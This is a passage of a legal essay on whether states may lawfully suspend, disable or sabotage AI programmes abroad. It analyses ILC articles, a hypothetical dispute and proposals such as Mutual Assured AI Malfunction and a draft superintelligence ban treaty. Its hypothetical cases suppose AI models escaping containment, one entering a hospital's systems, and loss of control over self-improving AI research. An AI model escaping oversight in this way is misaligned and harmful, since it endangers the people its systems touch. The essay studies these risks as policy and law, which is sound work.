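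A countermeasure can aim to end a programme only if no one could run that programme with proper care. If no known safeguard could contain a planned system, and its escape would probably kill millions, a careful government would have to refuse permission. If it allowed the work anyway, an affected state could demand that the work stop, because nothing less would end the breach.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a possible case of this kind, an "intelligence recursion" in which AI systems carry out AI research by themselves and design ever more capable successors. It argues that, even with the best existing safeguards, losing control of such a process at full speed is "highly likely and the default". A host government that accepted this assessment and still allowed the process to begin would find it very hard to show that it had taken due care.

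The host government could reply that Article 3 of the Prevention Articles requires states to prevent significant harm "or at any event to minimize the risk thereof", which suggests that some risk may remain. It could add that Article 9 lets the state of origin proceed after talks fail, and that giving an affected state the power to end the programme would closely resemble the veto that the ILC refused to give affected states. It could also cite Article 14(3) of the Responsibility Articles, under which a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event only when the event occurs.

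None of these replies is conclusive. If every way of running the system carries a large risk of catastrophe, refusing permission may be the only way to minimise that risk. Article 9 also preserves the affected state's other rights. Article 14(3) is the most serious obstacle, because it might rule out any countermeasure over inadequate safeguards until harm occurs. It would not rule out countermeasures over a failure to assess, notify or consult, since those duties require particular steps whether or not an accident follows.

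Even in the strongest case, the affected state's demand would have to be conditional. Due diligence leaves the host state a choice of means, so the affected state could require it to stop the work only until it could show adequate control. If someone later developed a good enough safeguard, the countermeasure would have to end, even if the affected state still wanted the programme closed. A countermeasure could lawfully aim to end the work permanently only if a treaty or some other rule banned that work.

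### A hypothetical dispute

In this invented example, a company in State A is training an AI model that can carry out cyber operations by itself. The company's previous model escaped from a test and entered a hospital's computers in State B. The two states have no treaty on AI, but a research agreement guarantees State A's laboratories time on State B's public supercomputer.

On 1 March, State B asks State A to apply the notification procedure in the Prevention Articles. It encloses the hospital's records and published tests of the earlier model, because Article 11 requires a documented explanation. On 1 April, State A replies that the company has examined the risk and found nothing significant. This reply will later be State B's best evidence, because it shows that no official has evaluated the company's work.

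State B is dissatisfied and asks for consultations, which begin on 15 April with an agreed limit of sixty days. It requests an independent test of the company's containment and a suspension of the training until the test is complete. State A refuses both, and the talks end on 14 June. State B then proposes an impartial fact-finding commission, which State A also rejects.

If the dispute began with State A's reply, the six-month wait in Article 19 of the Prevention Articles would last until 1 October. State A could then decline to nominate a member until 1 January, when State B could ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint a single investigator. The inquiry would begin at least ten months after State B's first letter. By then, the company might have finished training the model and put it to use.

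State A could also reply that it never accepted Article 19, or the suspension procedure in Article 11, as binding. State B would therefore be unwise to base a countermeasure on State A's refusal to follow either article. State B's best claim is that State A allowed a dangerous activity to start without assessing the possible harm abroad, because the ICJ has twice held that states must assess such risks.

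On 20 June, State B gives State A formal notice of this claim under Article 43 of the Responsibility Articles. It calls on State A to evaluate the risk, share the results and halt the training in the meantime. State A does not answer. On 20 July, State B announces that it will suspend the supercomputer time in two weeks and offers to negotiate. It suspends the time on 3 August.

State B's suspension of access is probably a lawful countermeasure if State A is in breach. State B has used no force and can restore the access in a day. The International Law Commission also thought that a countermeasure was more likely to be proportionate if it concerned an obligation close to the one breached, and both obligations here concern advanced computing. But State B must check that the research agreement does not forbid suspension, and must follow any procedure in it that covers the dispute.

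If State B had learned of the project only ten days before the training was due to start, it could have called on State A to comply and then suspended the access without further notice. A fact-finding commission would not have prevented this, because its findings are not binding. But if State A had paused the training and both governments had taken the dispute to the ICJ, State B would have had to restore the access while the case was pending.

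In September, State A's regulator evaluates the project, orders two changes to the containment and sends State B a summary. State B still considers the project too dangerous, but it must restore the supercomputer time unless it can show that the evaluation was a sham or that the remaining precautions fall short of due care. It may continue to refuse visas to the company's staff, since that is retorsion.

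State B also runs a legal risk, because a tribunal might later decide that the danger from the model did not come from "physical consequences" and that the duties in the Prevention Articles therefore never applied. Unless State A had breached some other duty, State B would then have broken the research agreement without an excuse and would owe reparation for the lost computing time.

### Withholding a benefit, disabling a cluster and destroying it

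If State B doubted that losing supercomputer time would persuade State A to do anything, it might consider acting directly against the company's training cluster, the linked computers on which the company trains the model.

| Response by State B | Main obligation it would break | Can State B undo it? | Likely legal result if State A is in breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending the supercomputer time | The research agreement | Yes | Lawful |
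| Temporarily disabling the cluster | Respect for State A's sovereignty | Perhaps | Disputed, and hard to justify |
| Permanently destroying the cluster | Respect for sovereignty, and probably the ban on force | No | Unlawful |

Temporarily disabling the cluster could in principle be a countermeasure, because Article 49 also covers obligations outside treaties. State B would have to give the required notice, cause no lasting damage and let the cluster resume work once State A had complied. It would also have to show that disabling the cluster was a proportionate response to a missing assessment, which would be difficult if the cluster also ran services for hospitals or for customers in other countries. State B would remain responsible to any third state whose rights it violated.

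Disabling the cluster may also fail the requirement that a countermeasure aim to induce the other government to comply, because it would impose the suspension State B wanted, whatever State A decided. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, Czechoslovakia used a similar kind of self-help when it took control of the river instead of only putting pressure on Hungary. The court did not rule out all such measures, but its decision offers little support for a state that wants to enforce its own solution.

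Permanent destruction fails several conditions. A physical attack on a data centre is a use of force, which Article 50 excludes. The *Tallinn Manual* treats cyber operations similarly when their scale and effects are comparable to those of ordinary force. Even if the destruction did not count as force, State B could not restore the cluster after State A complied. State B would also have ended a still-lawful activity in response to State A's failure to supervise it.

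### The proposal to sabotage dangerous AI projects

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival powers to sabotage AI projects that threaten their survival. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. In their account, states would begin with espionage and could escalate to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary and hope the threat of sabotage will postpone superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

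The proposal is a theory of deterrence and is not presented as a set of countermeasures. It would fail as a legal justification because it doesn't require a prior breach. Under the proposal, a state can expect sabotage if "any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk", but under Article 49 a rival's belief is not enough. A project also counts as a threat even if its makers keep full control of the AI, because the AI could give one state overwhelming power. General international law doesn't forbid a state from becoming stronger than its rivals, so that threat alone is not a breach.

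A state that sabotages an AI project has a better argument when the danger is loss of control over the AI, because the host government might have neglected its duty of care. But covert sabotage would still fail the requirements in Article 52. Even in an emergency, the injured state must first call on the host state to comply, which is hard to do while concealing that it intends to act.

A physical attack would be unlawful as a countermeasure no matter how careless the host government had been. Threatening one could be unlawful too, because Article 50 also excludes the threat of force. This is a problem for deterrence, which works only if the other side knows about the threat. A state that openly threatened to bomb a data centre over an AI project might itself commit a wrongful act, and the host state could then take countermeasures against it.

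A group of critics that included the RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied that these critics mistake self-defence for aggression. Hendrycks and Khoja argued that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and that its pursuit of superintelligence could count as an act of war.

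Lawful countermeasures are also unilateral and coercive, so calling a measure unilateral and coercive does not show that it is unlawful. A claim of self-defence is harder to sustain. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may act against an attack that is about to happen, but training a model is not an attack, and it may be years before anyone uses the model as a weapon, if anyone ever does. A model's accidental escape is even harder to treat as an armed attack, because nobody has decided to attack.

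Hendrycks and Khoja compare the strategy to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear work under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and no comparable treaty limits AI. Even a proven breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would not by itself allow another state to use force. The comparison is good evidence that powerful states sometimes sabotage programmes they fear, but weak evidence that the law allows it.

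Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the strategy would succeed even as deterrence. They point out that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch, so a country that advances gradually may never cross a clear line. Sabotage might fail or provoke a dangerous escalation. They also note that people now see training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable, which is close to how international law classifies the two.

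Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the start of an intelligence recursion would be a usable line, and that deterrence can tolerate some ambiguity. They note that laws often rely on vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence behaviour. This is a fair point, since due diligence is also a vague standard. But states have accepted due diligence as law, so it can bind them, whereas a line that one government draws for another is not binding on the other.

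They also suggest that, if other communication fails, a state can use early acts of sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far. Under Article 52, the state must give the warning before it acts.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments come to understand the danger. That may happen, because states can make new law by treaty or by acting consistently in the belief that the law permits what they do. Until then, the strategy's lawful parts are its proposals for communication, inspections and agreed thresholds. An affected state could support these with retorsion. Hendrycks and Khoja say the supply chains for the best AI hardware are fragile enough that powerful states could block them for months or years. Withholding that hardware might be slower and less certain than sabotage, but it would not require force.

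### How a treaty ban would change the position

A treaty could create the prohibition that general international law lacks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

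Each party to the draft treaty would promise not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone within its jurisdiction from doing so. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring.

Suppose a company in State A begins a run of 3 × 10^24 operations, three times the limit in the draft treaty. Without the treaty, State B would have to prove that the project was dangerous, that the rules on hazardous activities covered it and that State A had been careless. If both states were parties, State B would need to prove only the size of the run and State A's failure to prevent it. State A could not defend itself by saying that the company only wanted a better translation service, because the parties would presume that unauthorised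 work beyond the limits was aimed at superintelligence.

Stopping the run would then be the only way to end the breach. An affected state could therefore take countermeasures to get the run stopped, even if State A had supervised the company closely and the safeguards were excellent.

The treaty would also have its own procedures, and under Article 55 of the Responsibility Articles these would prevail over the general rules where the two differed. In Scher and colleagues' draft, a party would have to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, could order an inspection with access within 24 hours, require a party to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. This process is far faster than the one in the Prevention Articles.

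But the Council would make such decisions by consensus, so either of its first two members could block action against itself. An injured party might then have to return to ordinary countermeasures, if the final treaty did not exclude them.

The draft also authorises "Protective Actions" against anyone who pursues superintelligence in violation of its terms, including states outside the treaty. As a last resort, these could include cyber operations, the seizure of chips and military attacks on AI hardware. The acting state would have to explain its purpose publicly and stop once the threat had ended. Other parties would promise not to treat a measured action as aggression or to retaliate against it.

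These provisions would make lawful some sabotage between parties that is now wrongful, because an act against a state is not wrongful if that state has validly consented to it. The legality of military action would remain doubtful, because the UN Charter prevails over other treaties and lawyers disagree about whether a state can consent in advance to an attack that it opposes when the time comes.

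The treaty could not have the same effect on states outside it, because a treaty binds only the states that accept it. A non-party's AI programme would be no more unlawful than before, and sabotaging it would still wrong that state unless some other rule justified the sabotage. Scher and colleagues rely on self-defence, which has the same weakness here as in Hendrycks and Khoja's argument. The UN Security Council could authorise force, but any of its five permanent members could veto this. The trade restrictions and visa bans that the draft lists as earlier steps are much safer legally, because many of them are retorsion.

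Scher and colleagues suggest that states could begin with transparency and confidence-building measures before agreeing to a full ban. If State A promised in such a limited treaty to report large training runs and then concealed one, State B could take countermeasures to obtain the report, but not to end the training.

### Acting out of necessity

An affected state that can't identify a breach might plead necessity instead. Necessity can excuse an otherwise wrongful act even if the state harmed by that act did nothing wrong, so the plea could apply even if the host government had controlled the AI project carefully. Under Article 25 of the Responsibility Articles, the act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril", and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community. A state also can't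 plead necessity if it contributed to the emergency or if the obligation it broke excludes the plea.

Suppose State B learns that a model in State A is about to escape and will probably disable State B's hospitals, and State A's officials are not answering. Briefly disabling the cluster running the model might qualify as necessity if State B had no other way to protect the hospitals. The plea would fail if State B could protect them by disconnecting them from the internet for a few days, however expensive or inconvenient that was.

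Most of the harms feared from advanced AI are less immediate. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, Hungary pleaded necessity because it feared that the dams would damage the environment and its water supply. The ICJ rejected the plea, finding that the dangers were too uncertain and that Hungary had other ways to respond. It accepted that a distant peril could count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable. A disaster to which experts assign widely different probabilities would probably not meet that test, even if their average estimate were high.

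A tribunal might also find that the rivals in the sabotage proposal had contributed to the emergency and so could not plead necessity. If State B had been racing to build the same kind of system, State A could argue that the race had pushed both countries into taking greater risks.

Necessity can't excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, so it would not justify an act of aggression such as bombing the laboratory. A state that successfully pleads necessity may also still owe compensation. Article 27 leaves open whether it must compensate for any material loss, and Hungary accepted in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* that necessity would not have relieved it of a duty to compensate its partner. If State B justifiably disabled the cluster for a month and the company lost $200 million, State B might have to pay for that loss.
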